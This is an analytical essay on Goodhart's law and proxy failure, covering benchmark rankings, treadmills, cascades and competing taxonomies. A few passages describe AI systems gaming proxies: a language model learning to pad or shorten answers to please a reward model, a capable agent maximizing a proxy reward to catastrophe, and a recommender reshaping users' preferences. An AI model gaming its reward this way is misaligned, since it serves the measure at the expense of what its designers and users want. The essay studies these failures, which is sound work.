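The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this difficulty is general. If there are at least three systems and two metrics, no rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into one consistent overall ranking while meeting these conditions:

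- *Pareto:* If every metric ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* The overall order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B, not on any other system.
- *No dictator:* No single metric always determines the overall order.

Majority comparison meets these three conditions but can produce a cycle. Ranking systems by how often they beat the others avoids cycles but violates independence. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, illustrate this with three systems and nine tasks. The first two systems tie with 10 wins each. Adding a fourth system leaves each task's ranking of the original three unchanged, but the second system beats the fourth on all nine tasks while the first beats it on only six, so the second now leads by 19 wins to 16.

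Zhang and Hardt measured the instability of eleven real benchmarks that rank models by such wins. In each, they took the top 20% of models and searched for weaker models that would most change the order of that group if added. In more than half of the benchmarks, they could move at least one model by at least half the length of the ranking. Benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.61. Because they searched for the most disruptive additions, these results are closer to worst cases than to what usually happens when a new model is added.

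Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so it need not apply to a benchmark that averages the scores themselves. But an average treats a point on one task as equal to a point on another, and a task with widely spread scores can dominate the result. Zhang and Hardt also tested seven such benchmarks by simulating random errors in the answer keys. These errors shrink the differences between models on a task without changing their order. The overall rankings still changed, and the correlation between disagreement among tasks and instability in the overall rankings was 0.96.

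Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they studied, but they were searching for them, so that count doesn't show how common cycles are. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, majority comparison gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The share was 100% when all three metrics measured accuracy, and 80.84% when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency.

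They also tested conditions that rule out cycles. One is that the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others progressively lower in either direction from it. When this holds and the number of metrics is odd, majority comparison always gives a consistent ranking that meets Arrow's conditions. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which applies only to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings. The condition held in all 57 subjects for 40.9% of the sets of models and metrics they tried.

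### Whether aggregation adds a category

The translation example supports the footnote in which Manheim and Garrabrant say that several metrics follow "similar dynamics" to a single one. The weaker of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them:

min(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2.

If the client's earlier suppliers each offered similar levels of speed and accuracy, the gap between the two was small, and half the sum was a good estimate of the goal. Paying for the sum moves the agency to a corner where half the sum and half the gap are both 5. This is extremal Goodhart by model insufficiency, because the formula leaves out the gap, which hardly mattered in the familiar range. Because the agency has its own interests, the case is formally a cobra effect that works through extremal Goodhart.

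Training on correctness plus brevity fits a different category, causal failure, because the model can learn to shorten its answers without improving them, just as it can learn to pad them when a reward model favours length. If the model counts as an agent with its own goals, the failure is adversarial. The case of Holmström and Milgrom's teachers is a cobra effect, since the bonus gives them a reason to put less effort into encouraging curiosity.

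The failure caused by omitting attributes also fits the classification. The recommender's proxy and utility rise together at first and diverge only once the omitted attributes have fallen far enough to matter. This is again model insufficiency if the system is the designers' tool. The theorem also allows utility to fall from the start. There may then have been no useful relationship to break, in which case the definition excludes the failure.

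Cyclic rankings do not reduce in this way. They can arise when every measurement is exact and nobody is optimizing anything, as in the comparison of the three language models. The formal setting can't represent them because it gives each state a single number, M(s), and no three numbers can form a cycle in which each is greater than the next. The footnote is therefore wrong about some ways of combining metrics.

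One could reply that the regulator should use a rule that does produce a number, such as average rank. That number depends on which other systems are in the comparison, but the state can include them, just as it can include the warmth of the thermostat's sensor. Such a rule restores M(s), but the instability is still not a Goodhart effect. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in a comparison, Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. The addition caused this reversal without any selection on the score or attempt to raise it.

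Averages over groups of people can also mislead without pressure. Manheim cites rankings of American states by educational results, where a state can do better for every group of pupils and still rank lower overall. Suppose two groups of pupils average 80 and 60 points in one state, and 78 and 55 in another. If the first group makes up 20% of pupils in the first state and 80% in the second, the overall averages are 64 and 73.4, so the second state ranks higher even though both of its groups score lower. This is a problem of validity, because the overall average was a poor guide to teaching from the start.

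Of the mechanisms considered here, only inconsistent rankings fall outside the four categories. This is because they don't meet the definition of a Goodhart effect, so they aren't evidence that the list needs a fifth category.

A seller who controls the order of comparisons can still exploit a cycle to choose the result. If a buyer compares two of the language models and then compares the winner with the third, whichever model enters last will win. This is an adversarial effect if the buyer has a definite goal and the seller's choice harms it. But a cycle often means the buyer has not decided what they want. In Manheim's example, a committee's members have incompatible goals, and a compromise metric may leave the conflict unresolved. Optimizing less would not help the buyer or the committee, who first have to decide how much of one goal to give up for another.

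## Repeated rounds and nested levels of proxy failure

The four categories describe how the relationship between a proxy and a goal breaks, but not what happens once the regulator notices. Moldoveanu (2024) gives an example in *Regulator and agent sophistication as an explanation-generating engine for proxy failure dynamics*, a commentary on the article by John and colleagues. A company pays a salesperson a commission of 10% on the first $1 million she sells in a quarter, 15% on the next million and 20% on anything above that. She expects to sell $4 million this year, which would earn her $400,000 if she spread the deals evenly over four quarters and $650,000 if she got them all to close in one. If the company switched to a flat rate, she could look for ways to have more revenue counted, or take over her colleagues' clients. Moldoveanu doubts that such repairs solve the problem, because the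 company hired her for knowing more about selling than it does, and that knowledge also helps her find the next weakness.

Each step in this contest is an ordinary cobra effect, but John and colleagues examine the contest as a whole and what happens when the regulator is itself an agent in a larger system. They describe three patterns, the *proxy treadmill*, the *proxy cascade* and *proxy appropriation*. They call these consequences of proxy failure and do not offer them as additions to the four Goodhart categories.

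### Where the pressure comes from

John and colleagues use "regulator" and "agent" broadly. A regulator can be a government, a market or the peahens in a population, and an agent can be an employee, an embryo or a pattern of activity in the brain. They attribute goals to animals and organs only as shorthand, because it is often useful to describe an evolved system as if it were pursuing a goal.

They give three reasons why regulators can rarely do without a proxy. First, regulators often can't observe the goal directly. The officials in Hanoi couldn't keep a running count of live rats, and even with a perfect count they would not have known whom to pay. Second, regulators can't foresee every consequence of what they reward. Third, regulators have to choose between options, and choosing consistently means ranking the options on what is in effect a single scale.

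Pressure towards failure arises when feedback based on the proxy has consequences for agents and some actions affect the proxy and the goal unequally. The pressure grows with the stakes. Random variation will eventually produce actions or traits that raise the proxy with little effort or few resources, and selection will keep them, so the pressure exists even if nobody looks for a loophole.

To see how much the second condition explains by itself, suppose that each available action has normally distributed effects on the proxy and the goal, with a correlation of 0.8. With two actions, the better one for the proxy is also the better one for the goal about 80% of the time. As the number of actions grows, the chance that the same action is best for both falls towards zero. This supports the hypothesis that complexity makes the proxy and the goal diverge. But the best action for the proxy will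 still usually be very good for the goal, so the result is only a regressional shortfall. Serious harm requires actions like rat farming, which greatly raise the proxy and damage the goal. Complexity may make such actions more likely, but it does not guarantee them.

### Why the pressure need not end in failure

Some proxies are hard to fake because the goal, or something closely tied to it, directly causes them. Biologists call these *index signals*. In other cases the proxy becomes less accurate, but the regulator can tolerate the loss.

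Nonacs (2024), in *The cost of success or failure for proxy signals in ecological problems*, describes an example of such tolerance. Many poisonous animals have bright colours that warn predators, and many harmless species have evolved to look like them. Colour can become a very inaccurate guide to danger, yet the system rarely collapses. Suppose a predator gains 1 unit from eating a harmless animal and loses 20 from eating a poisonous one. It does better to avoid bright prey as long as more than one bright animal in 21 is poisonous, so mimics could make up 95% of bright animals without changing its best choice. The spread of mimics has weakened the relationship between colour and poison, so one could call this an adversarial Goodhart effect. But the predator has no reason to respond differently, so there is no second round.

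Other proxies mislead people without getting worse through use. In *Proxies, heuristics, and goal alignment*, Burns (2024) notes that mental rules of thumb are proxies too. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Heavy news coverage can make this rule fail, but relying on the rule does not make it less reliable. Burns suggests that successful rules of thumb last because memory has no goals that conflict with those of the person deciding. The bounty in Hanoi might have worked reasonably well if residents had wanted fewer rats as much as the officials did. He concludes that the remedy for a failing proxy may be to bring people's goals closer together rather than to find a better proxy.

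This is useful advice for an employer, but if John and colleagues are right about addiction, proxy failure doesn't require conflicting goals, because the competing patterns in the brain have none. Their first condition explains the rules of thumb more simply. Nothing rewards a person's memory for producing vivid examples, so no pressure builds up.

### The proxy treadmill

In a proxy treadmill, agents find an easier way to raise a proxy, the regulator demands more of it or changes it, and the agents adapt again. Dakota McCoy, one of the theory's four authors, and the biologist David Haig introduced the idea in 2020 to explain a conflict between mothers and embryos. A mother's body ends some pregnancies early if chemical signals indicate that the embryo is unlikely to thrive. According to McCoy and Haig, one of these signals was originally luteinizing hormone. Embryos of primates and horses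 then evolved a hormone that mimics it, chorionic gonadotropin, which human pregnancy tests detect. An embryo that made more of it was more likely to survive, whether or not it was healthier.

John and colleagues list three signs of a treadmill and see all three in this case. *Instability* means no arrangement lasts, because agents keep finding new ways to raise the proxy. *Escalation* means agents produce more of the same proxy and regulators require more. Embryos now make what one researcher called "heroic" amounts of the hormone, and mothers' bodies require them. *Elaboration* means the proxy changes in kind. Mutations altered the hormone so that it stayed in the mother's blood longer, which raised its concentration. Similarly, once grades have inflated, selectors may start to look at activities outside class. The evidence for successive rounds in pregnancy is indirect, because McCoy and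 Haig infer them from traces in the genomes of living species.

Escalation can occur without any lasting loss of information. Suppose an embryo's hormone level is 10 units plus its viability, which averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A mutation unrelated to viability adds 2 units to the hormone level. Embryos that carry it survive more often, so it spreads.

| Share of embryos with the mutation | Average hormone level | Correlation between hormone and viability |
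|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 10.2 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 11.8 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 12.0 | 1.00 |

While the mutation is spreading, the hormone becomes a worse guide to viability. Once every embryo has the mutation, the hormone is as good a guide as it was at the start, but the mother's body has to require 2 more units to reject the same share of embryos. Ten such mutations in a row would raise the average to 30 units and leave the correlation at 1. Someone who compared the proxy with the goal before and after would find no Goodhart effect, only a large increase in the hormone embryos have to make. John and colleagues describe inflation as the natural result wherever performance matters only relative to others, and they accept that some proxies stay informative throughout.

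A regulator may also be unable to leave a treadmill on its own. Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, but no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy. McCoy and Haig compare this with the statistician Ronald Fisher's argument about peacocks. A peahen that preferred short tails would tend to have short-tailed sons, whom other peahens would reject. Long tails can therefore persist even if they don't indicate a male's health.

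Suppose two universities have equally able students, grades at both are normally distributed with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and employers interview anyone with at least 3.5. Half the students at each university get an interview. If one university lowers all its grades by 0.2, only 16% of its students get one. If both lower their grades and employers reduce the cutoff to 3.3, half the students at each get interviews again. A model with one regulator can't represent this problem, because the universities are both regulators and the obstacle for each is what the other does. Manheim's accidental steering, in which several fishing fleets together exhaust a stock, comes closer, since it also calls for coordination.

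### When treadmills start and stop

The claim that treadmills are common conflicts with a long-standing view in biology. On that view, a signal can stay reliable if it is expensive, because only fit animals can afford much of it. Harris (2024), in *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals*, argues that the two sides make different assumptions about speed. He compares three rates:

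- Δp, the rate at which receivers change how strongly they prefer the signal
- Δs, the rate at which senders invest more in it
- Δm, the rate at which each unit of the signal becomes cheaper to produce

If Δp is much larger than Δs, and Δs is much larger than Δm, receivers can abandon inflated signals, and costly signals can be stable. If Δm is larger than Δs, cost no longer limits the signal, so even a costly signal will inflate and lead to a treadmill unless Δs is very small. If Δp is low compared with Δs, inflated signals last longer, which slows the treadmill, but only because receivers keep using a poor proxy.

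Suppose a red patch takes 10 units of energy to produce, and a strong male fish can spare 12 units while a weak one can spare 6. Only the strong male can produce the patch. If males evolve a pigment that takes half as much energy, both can produce it, and females can distinguish them again only by requiring a patch twice as large. Something like this may have happened in nature. Some male fish make a different red pigment that may take less energy, and some male birds have feather structures that make them look more colourful without extra pigment.

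Harris offers a way to sort existing models but no new model. He notes that researchers had recognized that production costs might fall over time but had not modelled the process, and that a full model could state the conditions more exactly. John and colleagues say that formal models of proxy failure tend to be specific to particular fields, and that it is unclear what a general one would look like. They also suspect that standard methods in economics and ecology hide treadmills, because these methods often look for the point where a system settles down. They therefore rely mostly on analogy to argue that hormones, grades and bureaucracies follow the same dynamic.

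Browning and Veit (2024), in *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure*, doubt that the cycle has to continue. Researchers long judged animals' welfare by signs of stress, such as heart rate and certain hormones, which reveal little about whether an animal has good experiences. Browning and Veit expect that a few well-chosen measures, each causally linked to a different aspect of welfare, could end the constant revision. This is plausible, but animal welfare is a fairly easy case because signs of stress were incomplete from the start, and adding measures fills the gap. A harder test would be a case where agents had already learned to game each new measure.

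Regulators could also try to stop a treadmill by keeping their criteria vague. In *Subjective and objective corruption of intuition and rational choice*, Haig (2024) says that vague criteria give agents fewer opportunities to game an evaluation but give evaluators more opportunities to be unfair. His students press him for detailed marking schemes, which he resists providing.

### The proxy cascade

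In the theory's main example of a cascade, a firm's goal is profit, so its management judges the sales department by revenue. The department's goal is revenue, so it judges its staff by the number of telephone calls they make. Revenue is thus both management's proxy and the department's goal. The staff can make more calls by keeping each one short.

Suppose a salesperson has 400 minutes a day for calls. A ten-minute call leads to a sale 10% of the time, and a two-minute call 1% of the time. The salesperson can make 40 long calls a day and average 4 sales, or make 200 short calls and average 2. If each sale brings in $100 and the salesperson costs the firm $300 a day, the firm makes $100 a day with long calls and loses $100 with short ones.

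A single-round model with one regulator ends at this point, with the proxy up fivefold and the goal down. In a cascade, the loss also affects the regulator. The department misses its revenue target, which gives its managers a reason to change how they reward calls. If they don't, and the firm's management doesn't make them, the firm may go bankrupt. John and colleagues conclude that selection at the top of a hierarchy limits proxy failure at every level below it.

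The limit can be loose. At three sales a day, the firm would break even and could stay in business. Longer calls would bring in a fourth sale and $100 a day in profit, but the firm doesn't have to discover this unless a competitor forces it to. John and colleagues accept that lasting proxy failure may be a sign that higher-level pressures are weak.

Bartlett (2024), in *An updated perspective on teleonomy*, objects that selection can remove bad proxies and reward good ones that already exist, but can't create or fix any. Bankruptcy, for example, doesn't repair a bad bonus scheme. John and colleagues reply that selection is still a hard constraint, because a firm that stays unprofitable for too long will fail. The two positions are compatible. Market selection limits how bad a surviving firm's proxies can be, but someone inside the firm has to think of better ones.

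An anecdote about a Soviet nail factory, probably invented, shows what can happen without that constraint. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced millions of flimsy ones. They then rewarded it by weight, and it made a single enormous nail. A factory that depended on customers could not have sold the flimsy nails or the enormous one.

A cascade also leaves the proxy at the top unconstrained. Market selection keeps a firm's departments working towards profit, whether or not profit serves anyone else. Kapeller and colleagues point to academic publishers, which have profit margins of 20% to 40%. The publishers don't pay researchers to write or review articles, and the industry benefits from indirect subsidies and monopoly rights. High profits are therefore poor evidence that these firms serve science well, and a cascade within such a firm would only make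 it better at earning profits.

The cascade mostly restrains failure, so there is little reason to make it a category of failure in the four-way classification. It does show that the formal setting omits the consequences of a low G(s) for the regulator, who acts only on M(s). A firm whose profit falls too far, by contrast, goes out of business.

### Proxy appropriation

Sometimes a failure at one level serves a goal at another. Receptors in the mouth respond to molecules of the right shape, which in nature are mostly sugars, so sweetness is a proxy for nutritional value. The artificial sweetener aspartame fits the same receptors and tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so about 0.15 grams can replace 30 grams of sugar in a drink. Sweetness then no longer indicates energy, which defeats the evolved function of the receptors but serves people who buy the drink because they want sweetness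 without the energy.

The larger system can also gain at the smaller one's expense. Companies that sell addictive food exploit a failure in their customers' brains to increase profit. Pernu (2024) argues in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems* that whether a proxy has failed depends on the perspective of a more encompassing system. Addiction is a success from the perspective of the dopamine system alone. John and colleagues reply that the larger system does not always deserve priority. A market encompasses its customers, but the customers' goals should arguably come before the market's profits.

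Appropriation adds less to the 2018 classification than the treadmill does, because the adversarial model already gives the regulator and the agent separate goals, G_R and G_A. If the taste system is the regulator and the drinker is the agent, aspartame is a case of metric manipulation. The model does not show that the taste system is part of the drinker, or that the drinker, here the "adversary", is the person whose interests matter. These facts affect whether anyone should prevent the failure, but not how it happens.

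### Whose goal the proxy fails

Because the theory covers so many levels, people can disagree about whether a given case is a failure. Nonacs disputes two of the ecological examples. One is the peacock's tail, which would count as a proxy failure if females prefer long tails that make males less healthy. He argues that a peahen's evolutionary goal is to have more grandchildren than other peahens, and that a long tail is an accurate proxy for that goal because sons with long tails attract more mates.

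The other example is the race for a teat among newborn marsupials. In some species, mothers bear more young than they can feed, and an observer in 1920 counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues regard speed in this race as the mother's proxy for quality, and they suggest that a weaker infant can win by developing strong forearms while the rest of its body develops less. Nonacs replies that an infant gains no evolutionary advantage by reaching a teat if it then dies before it can reproduce. Selection should therefore produce the best balance between winning the race and surviving afterwards, which also serves the mother. He adds that the same animal is an agent as a newborn and a regulator as a mother, a difficulty that the original article does not address.

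In their response, John and colleagues call the view about peahens completely valid but deny that any system has a single correct goal. They imagine a second population of peafowl in which predators catch males with long tails. Other things being equal, this second population would waste less energy and be fitter on average, so the long tail is a failure from the standpoint of the population. They concede that treating the good of a population as a goal is contentious.

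This defence has a drawback, because John and colleagues themselves say that one can always describe a system in terms of some goal for which no proxy has failed. If observers can choose the goal that freely, finding a failure in nature depends partly on the observer. The 2018 definition settles the question for people by referring to the goal the optimizer intends, but peahens and opossums do not intend to maximize their descendants. Ecological cases can therefore show how repeated rounds might work, but they are weak evidence that the four categories leave something out.

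### Proxies that replace the goal

In *Proxy failure in academia*, Watve (2024) proposes three further phenomena. In *proxy complementarity*, several parties benefit from the same proxy and reinforce each other's dependence on it. Citations raise a journal's prestige, publishing in a prestigious journal helps a researcher's career, and funders who count such publications save the effort of reading the research. In *proxy exploitation*, an outside party profits from the proxy, as publishers do when they charge authors more for a prestigious journal. A *predatory proxy* "devours the goal itself", so that people come to regard papers and grants as scientific progress.

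John and colleagues welcome all three in their response. They find proxy exploitation close to their idea of appropriation, and they link predatory proxies to *goal displacement*, the sociological term for a means becoming an end. Complementarity may be more important than they suggest, because it can stop a cascade from working. A cascade works only if someone at a higher level suffers when the proxy fails. If journals, researchers and funders all gain from inflated citations, none of them has much reason to intervene.

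Predatory proxies are the hardest of the three to fit into the 2018 classification. Watve's example is research on type 2 diabetes, which he says has received huge funding and produced many papers without preventing or curing the disease or reducing deaths. That judgement is contentious, but the process he describes is possible. Suppose funders at first want better treatments and use publications as a proxy, but after some years want only publications. The proxy is then perfect for their new goal, though it may have failed completely for the old one. The 2018 definition does not specify which goal to use, and the same problem arises with a recommender system that changes what its users want.

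### Whether a sequence is a category

Each round of a treadmill passes the test for a reduction, so none requires a fifth mechanism. The salesperson who bunches her deals raises the metric without serving the company's goal, which is a cobra effect, and so is the next trick she finds. Embryos that secrete more hormone manipulate the metric directly, which is adversarial if we treat them as agents with their own goals.

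The sequence still has properties that no single round has. In the hormone example, the resources used rise over successive rounds, although the proxy ends up as accurate as it was at the start. Earlier rounds can also leave lasting effects. When the officials in Hanoi ended the bounty, people released the rats they had been farming and the rat population surged, so removing the metric did not restore the original situation.

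This dependence on history also distinguishes a treadmill from the basic model of performative prediction, an existing formal model of repeated rounds. In that model, the population depends only on the predictions now in use, so withdrawing them would bring the old population back, whereas agents in a treadmill keep what they have learned, inherited or bred.

One could enlarge the state, as with the thermostat's sensor, to include the farmed rats, the embryos' mutations and the grades at other universities. This would account for what agents carry over from earlier rounds, but not for a regulator who replaces the metric or raises the threshold because of what happened last time. The formal setting has a metric and a threshold, but no rule for how the regulator will change them.

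The treadmill is not a missing category, because none of these properties is a new way for a proxy and a goal to diverge. Manheim and Garrabrant classified individual failures, and a treadmill is a series of failures and repairs. But someone could classify every failure correctly and still be unable to predict whether another would follow, or whether the next repair would be worthwhile.

A company that considers only the current round should replace a commission scheme as soon as its staff learn to exploit it. But if it expects many more rounds, it might do better to pay a smaller commission, which gives staff less reason to look for the next loophole.

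## What the disagreement turns on

People can agree on every fact about the thermostat or the landline count and still classify them differently. They may disagree about whether optimization has to cause the failure, whether the goal, the metric and the population stay fixed while it happens, or what makes two failures different in kind.

### Whether optimization has to cause the failure

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires optimization to break an existing relationship between the proxy and the goal. Other writers use Goodhart's name more loosely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* applies the law to any proxy that omits features relevant to the goal, even if it omitted them from the start.

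*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a theorem about proxy rewards as a formalization of Goodhart's law. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it will do worse than one following an uninformed policy. The theorem also covers proxies that never tracked the goal. The paper's second theorem is closer to the 2018 definition. No matter how little information about the true reward is allowed, some proxy will improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A proxy that helps a weak agent but leads a strong one to catastrophe has a relationship to the goal that optimization can break.

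In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth defines a *proxy failure* by its outcome, as a case where maximizing the proxy eventually makes true utility, the value of the goal, go down. In Neth's example, the value of happiness x and beauty y is x + y, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. Someone who can measure only happiness maximizes x and ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If both started at 3, the total has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, it has risen from 4 to 4.25, and Neth doesn't count this as a decrease. But the total could have reached 6 along the way, since x can rise to 4 before beauty has to fall. Even under this definition, whether the second case is a failure depends on whether one measures the fall from the start or from the peak.

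Each definition covers cases that the other excludes. When a proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, selecting more strongly for high proxy scores weakens the correlation, but the goal's expected value keeps rising. This is a regressional Goodhart effect, but not a proxy failure in Neth's sense. When a proxy was negatively correlated with the goal all along, selecting high scores lowers the goal. Neth's definition includes this case, but the 2018 definition does not, because there was no useful relationship to begin with.

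*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* considers an even broader wording, under which the law covers any proxy that is imperfect but correlated with the goal, if attempts to optimize the goal through it will often fail. The table applies the three definitions to the candidates.

| Candidate | Optimization breaks the relationship (Manheim and Garrabrant) | Maximizing the proxy lowers the goal (Neth) | Optimizing through a correlated proxy often fails (*Some Comments*) |
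|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Yes | Only if the goal falls | Yes |
| Performative feedback | If using the metric breaks its link to the goal | If using the metric lowers the goal | If the user misses the goal |
| Drift without pressure | No | Only if pursuing the outdated metric lowers the goal | Yes, while some correlation remains |
| Proxies that never tracked the goal | No | If the relationship was negative | No, unless they had some correlation |
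| A badly combined score | If it once tracked the goal | If the goal falls | If it correlates with the goal |
| Rankings that form a circle | No | No, since there is no score to maximize | No, for the same reason |

Whether the thermostat case counts as a proxy failure depends on how the definition is worded. The controller warms the sensor while the room stays at 15 degrees, so the reading becomes useless. Neth's definition excludes the case because the room temperature, which is the goal, has not fallen.

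The definitions suit different purposes, and no experiment can show which is right. Someone deciding whether to pursue a proxy at all needs to know whether the goal will fall, whatever the reason. The 2018 definition is more useful after a proxy has failed, when people need to know whether optimization caused the failure. If it didn't, optimizing less won't restore the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

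Even when the definition is settled, the cause of a failure can be hard to establish. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the human taste for sugar as an example of an extremal effect. Sugar was scarce and correlated with nutrition when the taste evolved, but people now pursue it until it harms them. If the pursuit of sweetness led people to grow and refine more sugar, optimization took them outside the range in which the taste evolved. If sugar became cheap for unrelated reasons, much of the failure is drift. Classifying the case would require knowing how much sugar people would be eating if they had never sought it out.

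### What stays fixed

The 2018 setting has one metric, M(s), and one goal, G(s), which are both fixed functions of the state. A model in which more parts can change makes it easier to see what each candidate would add:

- The metrics are m_t(s, c), where t is the date, s is the state of the world and c is the state of the measurement channel. (This c is not the cutoff from the 2018 paper.)
- The score is a weighted sum, w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ and so on, with a weight for each metric.
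- The goal is g_t(s).
- The states come from a population D(θ), where θ is the prediction or policy in use. The population can also change with the date while θ stays the same.

None of the works discussed here proposes this model. It is only bookkeeping, and it proves nothing about which changes are common or harmful.

| Part | Candidate that changes it | Whether it can change in the 2018 model |
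|---|---|---|
| Channel, c | Tampering | Yes, if the state includes the channel |
| Population, in response to θ | Performative feedback | Yes, through selection or intervention |
| Population, with the date alone | Drift, as when mobile phones spread | The model has no dates |
| Metric's rule, m_t | Drift, as when M1 gained savings deposits | Only when someone sets the metric directly |
| Goal, g_t | Drift, as when officials come to want internet access | An agent's goal can, but the regulator's can't |
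| Weights, w | Aggregation, if someone revises the formula | The model has only one metric |
| None | Proxies that never tracked the goal | Nothing has to change |

A badly combined score may not require any of these parts to change either. The translation client's weights stay the same, and only the agency's work changes. Aggregation therefore adds a part to the model, and a weighted sum with fixed weights is itself a single metric.

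Which part has changed also depends on how one describes the state. Suppose a household's state includes whether it has a landline and whether it has a mobile phone. Then the counting rule and the goal of telephone access are both fixed functions of the state, and only the population has changed. If the state includes only the landline, the same history looks like a change in the goal, because most households without a landline now have telephone access.

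Adding variables to the state can also account for most of the other changes, as it did for the warmth of the thermostat's sensor. This helps less when the regulator's own goal changes, because that goal is the standard for judging whether the proxy has failed and so has to stay the same. In the 2018 paper, an agent's goal can change. After a cobra effect, for example, it is the agent's old goal plus the regulator's metric, written G_A + M_R.

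Suppose someone who spends their evenings reading long articles rates such an evening 8 out of 10 and would rate an evening of short clips 3. After a year with a recommender system that selects for clicks, they watch only clips, and they now rate an evening of articles 4 and an evening of clips 7. The value of their evenings fell from 8 to 3 by their old standard, rose from 4 to 7 by their new one, and fell from 8 to 7 if each evening is judged by the standard they held at the time. Adding their tastes to the state records the change but doesn't determine which of these three measures the system should have served.

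### What makes a category

Three of the four categories are defined by a mechanism and the fourth by an actor. The 2019 post *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* tries to match the categories to points in a sequence: what a designer wants, the best approximation of it that a chosen formalism can express, the objective the designer states, the code that runs, and the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

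The post assigns regressional effects to the gap between what the designer wants and the best approximation of it, and extremal effects to the gap between that approximation and the stated objective. For example, an objective may be indifferent to whether a robot breaks a vase, which is harmless until the robot's best route goes through the vase. Tampering belongs in the gap between the stated objective and the running code. The post classifies it as causal because the agent acts on something that affects the proxy but not the goal. This independently supports counting tampering as causal.

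The match is only approximate. According to the post, adversarial effects can occur anywhere between the designer's wishes and the code, and a poor choice of formalism may cause both extremal and regressional effects. The wind gauge in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper also fits poorly. They classify the effect as extremal, but the fault is in the instrument, which seems closest to the code that runs.

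One can also sort failures by how the proxy is built. Neth distinguishes proxies that omit some features of the goal, proxies that cover the same features with a simpler formula, and proxies that use other features correlated with the goal. This gives some aggregation failures their own category. The translation client, for example, measures the right features but adds them together, although the true value is the lower of the two.

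A fourth approach is to classify by outcome. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider a metric M equal to the goal G plus a discrepancy, and ask what happens as selection raises the cutoff for M. They distinguish four outcomes:

- *No Goodhart:* The metric stays positively correlated with the goal, and the expected goal approaches its maximum.
- *Benign:* The correlation goes to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum.
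- *Weak:* The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong:* The expected goal approaches its minimum.

The mechanism alone does not determine the outcome. When the goal and the discrepancy are independent, a heavier-tailed discrepancy generally does more damage. But Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low. In that case, the expected goal falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the cutoff and a larger b means a thinner tail. Doubling the cutoff divides the expected goal by 4 when b is 3 and by 16 when b is 5, so the thinner tail does more damage.

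The proxy treadmill suggests another way to classify failures, by how they develop over many rounds. These schemes don't compete directly, because a single case can be classified by its mechanism, actor, place, outcome and history. A list of mechanisms is therefore incomplete if it omits a mechanism, but not if it omits a kind of history.

Mixing two of these bases can make a case hard to place. One reader of Garrabrant's post applied the taxonomy to the habit of trusting people who agree with you, and tried to classify the effect of power, which makes others more likely to agree. The reader chose adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and invited others to argue for extremal. This is one person's experience and does not show how common the difficulty is, but there is a case for each of the three choices. The effect is adversarial if subordinates flatter a powerful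 person to gain favour, because they have goals of their own. It is causal if the powerful person sought power in order to hear agreement, because that person acted on a cause of the proxy. It is regressional if the powerful person merely prefers the company of people who agree, because power then adds noise to the selection.

Some published papers also use the labels loosely. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), a paper on AI systems that make financial decisions, calls an effect regressional when the proxy and the target share causes that break down outside the training distribution. In the 2018 paper's terms, shared causes suggest a causal effect, and leaving the training distribution suggests an extremal one.

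### A typology of mistaken beliefs

The typology that Mateusz presents as complete sorts failures by what the optimizer got wrong about a causal diagram:

- *Structure:* which variables affect which. Drug developers who target the protein plaques found in Alzheimer's disease make this mistake if the plaques are only a symptom.
- *Function:* the form of the dependence. Biologists once expected an animal's resting energy use to rise with the 2/3 power of its mass, but the 3/4 power fits better. For an animal 10,000 times heavier than another, the first rule predicts about 460 times the energy use and the second predicts 1,000 times.
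- *Randomness:* the distribution of the random components. Planners who underestimate how often extremely severe accidents happen will prepare too little for them.

Each mistake can be a *learning failure* (the belief was wrong from the start), a *transfer failure* (the belief had gone out of date) or a *non-interference failure* (the optimizer's own action made the belief wrong). This gives a table with nine cells.

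At least some cases of each of the five candidates fit this table. Tampering is a non-interference failure of structure, because the owner's diagram lacks an arrow that runs from the controller's action to the reading without passing through the room. Performative feedback is in the same cell if the bank doesn't know that its predictions affect borrowers. If the bank knows but misjudges the strength of the effect, the failure is one of function. The spread of mobile phones is a transfer failure of function, because having a landline is no longer as good an indicator of telephone access.

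Proxies that never tracked the goal are learning failures. One of Mateusz's examples is the bombers that returned from missions in the Second World War. Their bullet holes showed where a plane could take damage and still get home, so the statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour for the other areas. The language school made the mistake of judging from a similarly selected group, the former students who replied to its survey. The translation client's sum is a failure of function that was also present from the start.

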